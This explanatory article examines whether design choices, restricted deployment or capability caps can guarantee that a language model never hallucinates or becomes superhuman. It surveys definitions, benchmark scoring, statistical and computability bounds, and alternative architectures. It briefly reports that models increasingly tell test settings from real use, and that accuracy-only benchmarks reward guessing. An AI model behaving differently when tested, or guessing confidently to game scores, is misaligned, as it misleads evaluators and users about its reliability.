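# Can architecture, restricted deployment or capability caps guarantee that an AI system will not hallucinate or become superhuman?

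## What is being guaranteed, and what kind of guarantee it is

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its best-known fault is hallucination, which means presenting a false or unsupported statement as fact. A separate worry is superhuman capability, which means performing better than the best humans, either on one task (narrow) or on most tasks (general). Some developers and vendors say that their product cannot hallucinate, or cannot become superhuman, because of how they built it, where it runs or how they limited its performance.

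The restrictions behind claims that an AI system will not hallucinate or become superhuman are fixed answer lists, enforced output formats, machine-checked proofs, permission to decline a question, answering only from supplied documents, running without a network connection, building the system for a single task, training it only on human work, and caps on computing power, training data or test scores.

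Whether a system can say something false is independent of whether it can exceed its makers' abilities or intentions. A chess engine beats every human player but asserts nothing, so it cannot hallucinate. A chatbot well below expert level can still invent a court case.

### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which may reach a model as D, EEP, SEE and K. This can lead to errors in counting letters. In ten separate trials reported in the paper, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds the word contains.

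The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens.

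The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with over 100 independent experts on its writing team, describes how developers set the weights. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples and adjust the weights to reduce its mistakes. For a language model, that means raising the probability of the text that came next. The result is a base model. In post-training, they adjust the weights further, using worked examples of good answers or rewards for outputs that people prefer or that pass a program's checks. Once the model is in use, the weights usually stay fixed.

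A language model draws tokens without checking its statements against a record of facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely token, would make the answer more repeatable but wouldn't make it true. Standard models also give every token a probability above zero, so any string can come out, however rarely, unless other software cuts off the unlikely tokens.

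### The model and the system around it

A chatbot is more than a model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews existing definitions and proposes a working boundary between models and systems. It defines a model as trained parameters (the weights) and their architecture, the computational plan for using them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) belong to the system, as does any database used for retrieval, which means fetching documents and placing them in the model's input before it answers. The system may also include filters that screen the text going in or out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which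 is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

A guarantee must cover either a model's weights or the system built around them, and restricting the system does not change the weights. Sun and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Italian data protection authority's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, which cited the use of personal data in training. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, but the data may already have been embedded in the model, and disclosures could not remove it. Similarly, a vendor whose output filter blocks every unsourced claim can make a guarantee about the filtered product, but that guarantee does not cover the same weights run without the filter.

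### Four errors under one name

The word "hallucination" covers at least four errors, and a restriction that removes one of them may not touch the others.

- **A statement false about the world.** Asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, a model names Haruki Murakami. The winner was Jon Fosse.
- **A statement its source does not support.** A news article says that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. The model's summary says that the company exceeded expectations.
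- **A reference that does not exist.** Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each supplied a plausible title that he never used, and one moved his degree to Harvard.
- **A wrong choice from a fixed list.** A program must complete "She lost it and was completely out of..." with either "her mind" or "his mind", and picks "his mind".

The last example comes from a small proof by Kalai and colleagues. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so after "completely out of" it sees only "out of". Suppose half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", and the model picks "her mind" with probability *q* and "his mind" otherwise. Its error rate is ½(1 − *q*) + ½*q*, which is one half whatever *q* is. Both options on the list are good English, and the list doesn't help the model choose between them.

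The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. In machine translation it meant output unrelated to the source text, and researchers on summarisation then applied it to any passage that the source did not support, even a true one (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, 2025). Later work mostly uses it for claims that are wrong about the world. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls output that conflicts with world knowledge a factuality hallucination, with fabrication as a subtype, and output unfaithful to the input a faithfulness hallucination. Other authors classify hallucinations differently, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) counts the lack of a common framework as a serious obstacle to benchmarking.

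The disagreement can change whether a given answer counts as a hallucination. Suppose a user supplies the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", asks where Holmes lives, and gets the reply that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summarisation might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text, while someone who studies general question answering might call it correct. Liu and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to specify in advance which reference determines what is true, which part of it the model can draw on, and how to resolve conflicts between sources. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard.

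A buyer should notice that their definition excludes claims that the reference neither confirms nor refutes, which get the status "unknown". In one example, a model states that the fictional country of Freedonia has two million people, and the claim is marked unknown. Under the broader meaning, which includes unsupported statements, that claim is a hallucination.

Published hallucination rates can mislead in similar ways. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a 6,000-question test of factual knowledge, defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get fully right. A model that answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly therefore has a hallucination rate of 100%. Another model that answers 10 correctly and 45 wrongly, and declines the other 45, has a rate of 50%, although it made more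 than four times as many false statements. The measure is useful for showing what happens when a model lacks the answer, but it does not give the chance that a given reply is false. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also warns that this test's scale is not directly comparable with that of a leading summarisation test.

### Three ways to exceed the designers

"It cannot become more capable than we intended" is just as ambiguous. It may mean that the system will not outperform its makers at a task. A common scale from Morris and colleagues ranks systems by the share of people they outperform. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) gives the levels as competent (better than more than half of people), expert (more than 90%), virtuoso (more than 99%) and superhuman (everybody). The Go program AlphaGo is superhuman at Go but not even competent at anything else. A version of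 the scale in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) also lists the chess engine Stockfish and the protein-structure program AlphaFold as narrow superhuman systems. It classifies calculator software as "No AI", even though a calculator outperforms everyone at arithmetic. This suggests that narrow superiority causes little alarm by itself.

General superiority is a far higher bar. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) informally describes artificial superintelligence as a system "more intelligent and cognitively capable than large organizations of humans". A vendor can deny having built such a system and still sell a program that outperforms the vendor's own engineers at their jobs. Outperforming the engineers is also a lower bar than being superhuman, since they need not be the best in the world at the task.

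The claim may instead mean that the system has no abilities its developers failed to foresee. An unforeseen ability need not be superhuman. For example, a model may unexpectedly turn out to write passable malware, even if any professional could do better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be after release.

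The guarantee may also mean that the system will not become more capable after release. The developer tested one combination of weights, tools and computing time, and other people can change all three. They can connect the model to a web browser or to software that lets it plan and act over many steps, let it generate more intermediate reasoning before it answers, or train it further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them. A promise about future capability is therefore also a promise about what other people will do with the model, and few vendors are in a position to make it.

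### Four grades of assurance

Vendors use "guarantee" for assurances of very different strength.

A guarantee by construction holds for every input because the system cannot produce the excluded output. A program whose only possible outputs are "approve", "reject" and "refer" cannot cite a court case that does not exist. This is the strongest grade of guarantee. It requires no information about the users or their questions, but it does assume that the program runs as written. It covers only the outputs it excludes, so the same program can still approve the wrong application.

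Other properties are proved under assumptions, and the open question is whether a real product meets them. The main theorem of Kalai and colleagues is an example, although it proves that errors will occur rather than that they will not. It gives a lower bound on a base model's error rate. One of the terms subtracted in that bound measures poor calibration, the mismatch between the probabilities a model assigns and how often it is right. Calibration tends to be good after pre-training, but post-training can worsen it. If the mismatch is large enough, the bound drops to zero and the theorem, though still valid, no longer implies any errors.

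A statistical guarantee is a proven bound on how often errors occur, valid only under stated assumptions about the data. Suppose a vendor draws *n* questions at random from those that customers ask, and the system answers all of them correctly. The highest error rate *p* compatible with this result at 95% confidence solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly 3/*n*. If the system answers 6,000 questions without an error, the bound is about 0.05%, which would still allow about 500 wrong answers a day at a million questions a day. The bound no longer applies if customers start asking different kinds of questions.

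Most products are only tested. A score on AA-Omniscience describes performance on questions like those in the benchmark. A software agent generated them from authoritative sources, and filters kept the difficult and unambiguous ones. Jackson and colleagues did not draw the questions from any customer's traffic, so even with a sample of 6,000, the score is not a statistical guarantee for a customer's use. How far it applies to a law firm's or a hospital's questions is a matter of judgement. Another reason for caution is that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

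Unlike these scores, "never" is a claim about every input and, if the software draws tokens at random, about every possible draw for each input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, far too many to test. So no feasible amount of testing can establish the claim, though a single false answer would refute it. A vendor who says "never" needs a construction or a proof, because a test result can show only that false answers are rare on similar questions.

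### Two systems that never hallucinate

It would be easy to conclude that no such construction exists. Kalai and colleagues show otherwise with two deliberately trivial examples.

The first system always outputs "I don't know". Provided that "I don't know" does not count as a false statement, the system is guaranteed by construction to make none. Its coverage, the share of questions to which it gives a definite answer, is zero. Its rank on a test depends on the scoring. If only correct answers count, it comes last. Jackson and colleagues subtract wrong answers from right ones and do not penalize abstention, an explicit refusal to answer. They calculate that a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth among the 36 models they tested, because only three scored above zero.

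The second system combines a table of questions and answers with a calculator. It returns the stored answer to "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", calculates "3+8", and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It is modestly useful, and it shows that not every possible system must hallucinate. The important question is how much a system can do while keeping the guarantee.

This construction guarantees only that every answer comes from the table or the calculator. Whether the table is true depends on the people who filled it in and on the date, since some entries, such as the name of a prime minister, will go out of date. The system also recognises only questions in the exact form in which they were stored. Its owners can raise coverage by adding entries, though computability theory shows that no program can answer every well-posed question correctly. They could also raise coverage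 at once by using a language model to match a customer's wording to the nearest stored question. Every answer would still come from the table, but some might answer a different question from the one the customer asked.

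## Why a model trained to predict text makes false statements

The lookup table with a calculator makes no false statements because its owners chose everything it can output. A base model, which has only been pre-trained, has to assign probabilities to sentences that nobody chose and that appear nowhere in its training text. Some of those sentences are false, and learning theory gives a lower bound on how often the model will generate false ones, even when every sentence in the training text is true.

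### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved such a bound for arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Their example is a report that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. If the training text doesn't contain that fact, nothing distinguishes it from thousands of similar sentences about other people, dishes and days. In arithmetic, by contrast, a model can learn the rule that makes 572 < 120,523 true and apply it to new numbers.

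The proof deliberately assumes conditions that favour the model. The training data consist of *n* documents drawn independently from a world that never changes. Each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, and all these facts are true. The model only generates documents, so nobody can mislead it with trick questions. Kalai and Vempala also assume that false candidates vastly outnumber true ones (for example, the lunches people could have eaten far outnumber the ones they did eat) and that no unseen candidate looks more likely than the others.

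They then require the model to be calibrated. If a calibrated model generates each of a group of statements with a probability of one in a million, those statements appear on average in about one in a million real documents. The argument then takes three steps:

1. Some of the facts in future documents will be missing from the training data. Statisticians call the probability of meeting one of them the missing mass.
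2. A calibrated model must give at least roughly that much probability to statements it has not seen, because real text contains new facts at that rate.
3. The model cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and nearly all of them are false. So nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

The missing mass sounds impossible to measure, but an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing does it by counting the facts that appear exactly once. Suppose someone reads posts about strangers' lunches, and one post in five describes a lunch that no other post mentions. The next post then has about a one-in-five chance of describing a lunch that is new to the reader. With this estimate, the bound holds for at least 99% of training sets:

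hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√*n*

Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about lunches contain a fact that appears only once in the training data. A calibrated model would then invent about half of the lunches it describes.

The bound depends heavily on the assumption about unseen candidates. Suppose we assume only that they are all equally likely to be true, and allow some true ones to be much more common in text than others. The third term then grows in proportion to *n*, and *Innovation* (2026) points out that the bound becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough. The bound could still be informative for lunches, because they have so many false variants. Birthdays have only 364 false dates for each true one, so the bound needs the stronger assumption for them.

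The proof applies to any algorithm that turns training documents into a probability distribution over documents, including the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It gives no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala count the titles of books and articles among these facts, since publishers and indexes repeat them. Invented references, which are among the most notorious hallucinations, therefore need another explanation, such as a model too small to store everything. The argument also does not apply to a summary that contradicts its source, because software could check the summary against the source and filter out the mistake.

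### From generating answers to classifying them

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that receive prompts, to "I don't know" answers and to other kinds of error. They did this by reducing text generation to the yes-or-no question of whether a response is valid. A model that generates only valid responses must in some sense separate valid from invalid ones, so generating them is at least as hard as making that separation.

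To make this precise, they set up a classification test. Half of its items are prompts with responses taken from real text, which they assume to be free of errors. The other half pair a prompt with a wrong response, picked at random from all the plausible wrong ones. The base model itself serves as the classifier. If it gives a response a probability above a threshold, the response counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". The error rate of the model as a generator then satisfies

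err ≥ 2·err_iiv − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ

where the symbols have these meanings:

- **err** is the probability that the base model generates a wrong response to a randomly drawn prompt.
- **err_iiv** is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- **V_c** is the set of valid responses to a prompt *c*, and **E_c** is the set of plausible wrong ones. The bars count the members of a set. The fraction divides the largest number of valid responses to any prompt by the smallest number of wrong ones. The threshold is 1/min|E_c|.
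- **δ** measures miscalibration. Take all the responses above the threshold, and compare the total probability that the model gives them with their total probability in real text. The absolute difference is δ.

To see how the terms work, suppose users ask a base model for the birthdays of people its training data do not mention, and suppose real text always answers such questions with a date. Each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The best prediction gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. It misclassifies all the true dates, which make up half the test, so err_iiv is ½. No response is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × ½ − 2/364, or about 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

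Now suppose the model answers "I don't know" every time. It makes no errors. The classifier still gets half the test wrong, but the model now puts all its probability on a response that real text never gives in this example. δ is therefore 1, and the bound falls below zero. This model is consistent with the theorem even though it makes no errors, but it predicts text poorly.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the version published in *Nature*) gives the full proof, which treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The classifier's threshold is 1/K, where K is min|E_c|. The first kind of mistake is a wrong response whose probability under the model is above the threshold. For a given prompt, the test presents each such response with a probability of at most 1/(2K), so the model generates it at least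 twice as often as the test presents it. The second kind is a valid response at or below the threshold. These valid responses have some total frequency in real text, and a calibrated model must give nearly the same total probability to all responses in that range. But each prompt has at most max|V_c| valid responses, and each one in that range can take up no more than 1/K, so the rest of the probability must go to wrong responses.

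The bound matters little when δ is large, but pre-training tends to make δ small because it minimises a loss that measures how badly the model predicts real text. If the model gave the responses above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities by a common factor would lower the loss. At a local minimum, no such improvement remains, at least if the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. OpenAI's published measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account, since the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning (training on rewards) and less so afterwards.

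The classification view also helps explain why chatbots rarely misspell words but do invent dates such as birthdays, because spelling follows patterns that a classifier can learn and birthdays don't. Kalai and colleagues list other sources of misclassification. The model may represent the problem badly, as when tokens hide the letters of a word. The prompt may be unlike the training text. For example, the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may be rare in the training text, so some models may get it wrong. Training text also contains falsehoods, which models copy.

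### If 20% of birthdays appear once

For arbitrary facts, the general inequality leads back to a count of facts seen once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples *N*. With probability of at least 99%, any algorithm that learns from those examples produces a model with

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

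Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This omits the correction terms. Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. Then sr is 0.20, the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015, so the bound is 18% minus δ. With only a million statements and the same sr, the third term rises to 0.118 and the bound falls to under 8%.

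The 20% is a share of all mentions, not of people. Suppose the data cover a million people, 200,000 of them mentioned once and 800,000 mentioned ten times each. One person in five appears once, but the singleton rate is 200,000 divided by 8.2 million, or 2.4%. The model's errors need not be about the people mentioned once, because it could memorise those birthdays. The singleton rate is an estimate of how often a question will be about someone who is missing from the data.

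The figure of 18% depends on several conditions:

- The model is calibrated, so that δ is close to zero.
- Correct answers are random and independent of one another, so that no pattern reveals them.
- Users ask about people as often as the training text does. If they ask mostly about celebrities, the error rate may be far lower.
- The training text is free of errors, and there is only one way to write each answer. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors if either condition fails.

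The bound cannot be made much stronger in this setting, because Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient algorithm can produce a perfectly calibrated model whose error rate, in the example with 100 million statements, is at most about 20.1%. So the lowest error rate that a calibrated model can be guaranteed to reach is between 18% and 20.1%.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers usually post-train a base model before selling it. Post-training reduces hallucination, and it could teach a model to say "I don't know" about the birthdays it never learned. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests instead reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at a birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Under this scoring, guessing never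 scores worse than abstaining, however unsure the model is. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. Kalai and colleagues note that o4-mini comes out two points ahead on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. Yet it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If each correct answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4.

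Their remedy is to state the penalty in the question. The instructions might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0. With a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*), answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right exceeds *t*. At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points.

The *Nature* version adds an experiment that applies a simple check against hallucination to four leading models of late 2025. In this check, the model answered each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table gives average scores without and with the check.

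| Model | Accuracy, scoring rule not stated | Score with 1 point off per error, rule stated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced both false answers and accuracy for every model, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would drop it. With the penalty stated, the check raised all four scores. Without the check, every model scored below zero at penalties of 3 or 9 points and would have scored higher by always abstaining. According to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, this was not a controlled comparison between the models, since the researchers used default settings.

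This is good evidence that accuracy scores penalise a useful safeguard. It is weaker evidence about why today's chatbots hallucinate, because the experiment did not train any model under either scoring rule. It seems plausible that developers optimise for the scores they publish, but that depends on how the industry works, and the theorem does not show it.

### How far the bound reaches

A headline such as "hallucination is mathematically inevitable" goes further than this work. The title of Kalai and Vempala's paper contains the word "must", but they warn against reading the result that way, and Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. The bound concerns models that predict text well. Post-training can move a model away from the frequencies of real text, and a system that abstains whenever it lacks the answer has moved a long way. (The diagonal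 proofs of computability theory cover a wider class of programs, and they rest on different assumptions.)

Escaping the bound does not guarantee that a model will avoid false statements. A model that answers "1 January" to every question about a birthday is so badly calibrated (δ is about 0.997) that the bound falls below zero, yet it is wrong 364 times out of 365. If a vendor's product is poorly calibrated, that shows only that this theorem does not apply to it.

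Retrieval from a search engine can supply a missing birthday, and studies have found that it reduces hallucination. But when the search finds nothing useful, tuning a system for accuracy still favours guessing. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues on a related trade-off: for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. A narrower model can avoid the errors by giving up some of that range, much as the lookup table does.

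### Does writing one token at a time cause the errors?

A different explanation is that models make false statements because they are autoregressive, meaning that they produce text one token at a time from the tokens so far. The best-known critic of this design is the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) recommended autoregressive models for first drafts, polishing and help with code, but not for factual and consistent answers.

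His best-known argument is a short calculation. Let *e* be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent and no later token can repair one, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For *e* = 0.01, this is 37% at 100 tokens and under 1% at 500. On this view, more training can lower *e*, but only a different architecture could stop the probability of a correct answer from falling as answers get longer.

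The arithmetic is right, but errors are not independent, as the argument assumes, because each token depends on the earlier ones. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes how this can make matters worse. After one error, the model continues from corrupted text and moves further from what it would have written after correct text. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) estimates the risk of failure at step *t* as about *q*(1 + *c*)^(*t* − 1), where *q* is the risk at each step if all earlier steps are correct and *c* is how strongly earlier errors affect later steps. With *q* and *c* both at 1%, the risk would be about 2.7% by step 100. The formula is meant to give an intuition, and the paper does not fit *q* or *c* to any model.

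Dependence between errors can also increase the number of correct answers. Suppose that 100 answers of 100 tokens each contain 100 wrong tokens in total, an error rate of 1% per token. If the wrong tokens fall independently, about 37 answers are free of errors. If they come in clusters of 20, only five answers contain any, and 95 are correct. The average error rate per token therefore does not determine how many answers are right. Theorists have not settled whether dependence does more to help or to harm accuracy. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) refers to analyses in which deviations in meaning tend neither to grow nor to shrink as they spread.

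The assumption that errors are irreversible is weaker still. A model can write down a wrong intermediate result, check it and correct it before giving a final answer. Extra length can also prevent errors. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 failed to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK when it had to reply with only a number. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and reliably got it right. If every extra token only added risk, R1's longer output should have been less accurate. R1 also had further training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, but the result is hard to reconcile with a fixed *e*.

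Generating one token at a time does not in itself exclude any pattern of answers, because a model can represent any probability distribution over whole documents as a series of probabilities for the next token. The training objectives for next tokens and whole documents also match, because the log-probability of a document is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Kalai and Vempala conclude that next-token training is not a statistical cause of hallucination, but they allow that it may be a computational one. For example, a model with limited computing power may generate "Adam Kalai was born on" without first computing whether it can complete the sentence with the correct date.

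LeCun's formula gives good reason to worry about long outputs that nothing checks or corrects, but it does not prove that autoregressive models must fail. Even if a new architecture completely stopped errors from building up, users would still ask the model about facts missing from its training data.

### Energy-based and diffusion models

Some companies nevertheless market a different architecture as the cure for hallucination. The clearest example is Logical Intelligence, a start-up. LeCun has chaired its research board since January 2026, according to Business Today's *Yann LeCun joins Logical Intelligence as founding chair of research board* (2026). In a press release, the company blamed frequent hallucination on language models guessing words one after another.

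Its alternative, Kona, is an energy-based model, which gives each candidate solution a number called its energy. The energy is low if the candidate fits the problem's constraints and high if it breaks them, so the system looks for candidates with low energy. According to Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning*, Kona generates a whole chain of reasoning at once and can also score an unfinished chain, which shows where a step has gone wrong. The company's founder, Eve Bodnia, told SpaceDaily that Kona learns by correcting its own mistakes "rather than guessing the most likely answer".

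This could work well for problems whose constraints someone can write down, such as a Sudoku or a timetable. Most factual questions have no such constraints. For example, no constraint separates a stranger's true birthday from the 364 other dates, so a system that always returned the date with the lowest energy would resemble the model that always answers "1 January". It could abstain instead, but a language model can do that too. The only evidence for Kona so far is the company's own demonstrations, and nobody appears to have published an independent test of whether it hallucinates less.

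There is also independent evidence on diffusion language models, another alternative to autoregressive generation. A diffusion model typically starts with masked text and fills in the gaps over several passes, so it need not work from left to right. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) compares hallucination in the two kinds of model. It reports that leading open diffusion models match autoregressive ones on general benchmarks but also hallucinate, and that some of their failures are distinctive.

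*Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that describe pictures. The researchers gave each model 500 photographs and measured what share of the objects it mentioned were not in the picture. Dream-VL, a diffusion model, had the lowest share at 11.7%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an autoregressive model, had 14.0%, and two other diffusion models had 15.1% and 15.6%. The models differ in more than their method of generation, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of that method.

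One test compared two ways of generating text with the same diffusion model, Dimple. When the model described pictures using its normal diffusion method, 19.6% of the objects it mentioned were not in the picture. When it generated text autoregressively, that share fell to 16.2%, and the rate of language errors fell from 13.8% to 2.0%. This is only one model and one kind of task, but the result is the opposite of what the argument that errors compound in autoregressive generation predicts.

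## What computability theory rules out

The statistical bound covers only models that predict text well. Computability theory studies what programs can and cannot do, even with unlimited time and memory. Its results apply to any language model that runs on a computer, whatever its architecture, training or prompts. People use these results to argue that hallucination is inevitable and that nobody can certify what an AI system will do.

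### A truth that contradicts every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a program that takes a string of text, always finishes, and returns another string. It represents the truth as a function *f* that gives each question exactly one correct answer. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question differently from *f*.

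Their proof uses a diagonal argument, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others:

1. List the models. A model changes as it trains, so each of its states gets its own place in the list.
2. List all possible questions. Every question is a finite string, so there is a first, a second and so on.
3. Define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on down the list.
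4. Each model is then wrong on the question with its own number.

With three models and three yes-or-no questions, the construction looks like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **yes** | yes |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

The bottom row reverses the bold answers on the diagonal. Each model gets two questions right and one wrong. A fourth model would also get a question wrong, because the construction would add a fourth question and reverse that model's answer to it.

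A second theorem shows that each model makes infinitely many errors. If questions allow more than two answers, the correct answer to question n can be defined to differ from the answers of all the first n models. Model 1 is then wrong on every question, and Model 10 is wrong on every question from the tenth onwards.

The first two theorems of Xu and colleagues cover any list of models that a program can generate. One such list contains all models whose running time grows no faster than some power of the input's length, which they say includes all existing language models. No program can list all the programs that always finish and only those, so they apply the argument to other models one at a time, and each may need a different *f*. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) found a single truth on which every computable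 model errs infinitely often. No program can compute correct answers for that truth, since such a program would itself be a computable model that makes no errors.

### What the proof assumes

The construction defines the correct answers after the models have answered. Suppose Question 1 is "Is 7 a prime number?" and Model 1 answers yes. The construction then defines "no" as the correct answer, even though 7 is prime. The theorem shows that no training procedure succeeds in every conceivable world, but a vendor only has to succeed in the actual one. Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination is also inevitable in the real world because their formal world is part of it. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a truth defined to contradict a model may not correspond to anything a customer would ask.

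Any model that has to answer will get some real questions wrong. A simple example is "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", which a system that can only reply yes or no will get wrong either way. A more important example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case.

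*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that a model forced to answer whether programs halt makes infinitely many errors. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could store the correct answers to the questions it gets wrong in a table and use the model for the rest. The combination would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The correct answers were not chosen to contradict the model, and programmers do ask whether a particular loop will end. But the proof assumes that the model must say "halts" or "runs forever".

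Xu and colleagues also point out that some tasks are possible but slow. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* letters that use only *a* and *b*, so listing them takes at least 2ⁿ steps, or about a trillion when *n* = 40. A model whose running time grows only as a power of *n* cannot finish the list once *n* is large enough, although it could reply that the list is too long.

The proof also applies only when there are infinitely many possible questions. A finite list of questions can be answered without error from a table of correct answers, so the theorem does not show that a bank's chatbot must get one of its 5,000 standard questions wrong. Bowen Xu (2025) points out in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* that real inputs and outputs have a maximum length, so the number of possible questions is finite and enough data could in theory cover them all. In practice, there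 are far too many possible prompts, even short ones, for a complete table.

His other main objection is to the assumption that each question has a single correct answer. Under the formal definition, "I don't know" is an error whenever *f* gives a different answer. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli accept in their discussion that a model which never answers never hallucinates. They add, correctly, that once a model answers a question outside its training data, it hallucinates in some formal world, though that world may not be ours.

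### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

The theorem also gives no error rate. In slides for a talk, Suzuki shows how an infinite set of errors can have a tiny probability. Suppose the possible questions are numbered from 0, and users ask question *k* with probability (½)ᵏ⁺¹. A system that answers questions 0 to 19 correctly and all the others wrongly makes infinitely many errors. But the total probability of those other questions is (½)²⁰, so a user would get a wrong answer about once in a million questions.

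Suzuki and colleagues prove that some training procedure can push the probability of hallucination below any chosen level above zero, with any chosen confidence short of certainty. This holds even for the hostile truth in their own version of the diagonal theorem. They need three assumptions:

- Every answer in the training data is correct.
- The training questions are independent random draws from the same distribution as the questions that users will ask.
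- There are enough of them. The developer can calculate a sufficient number in advance only with some knowledge of how long users' questions tend to be.

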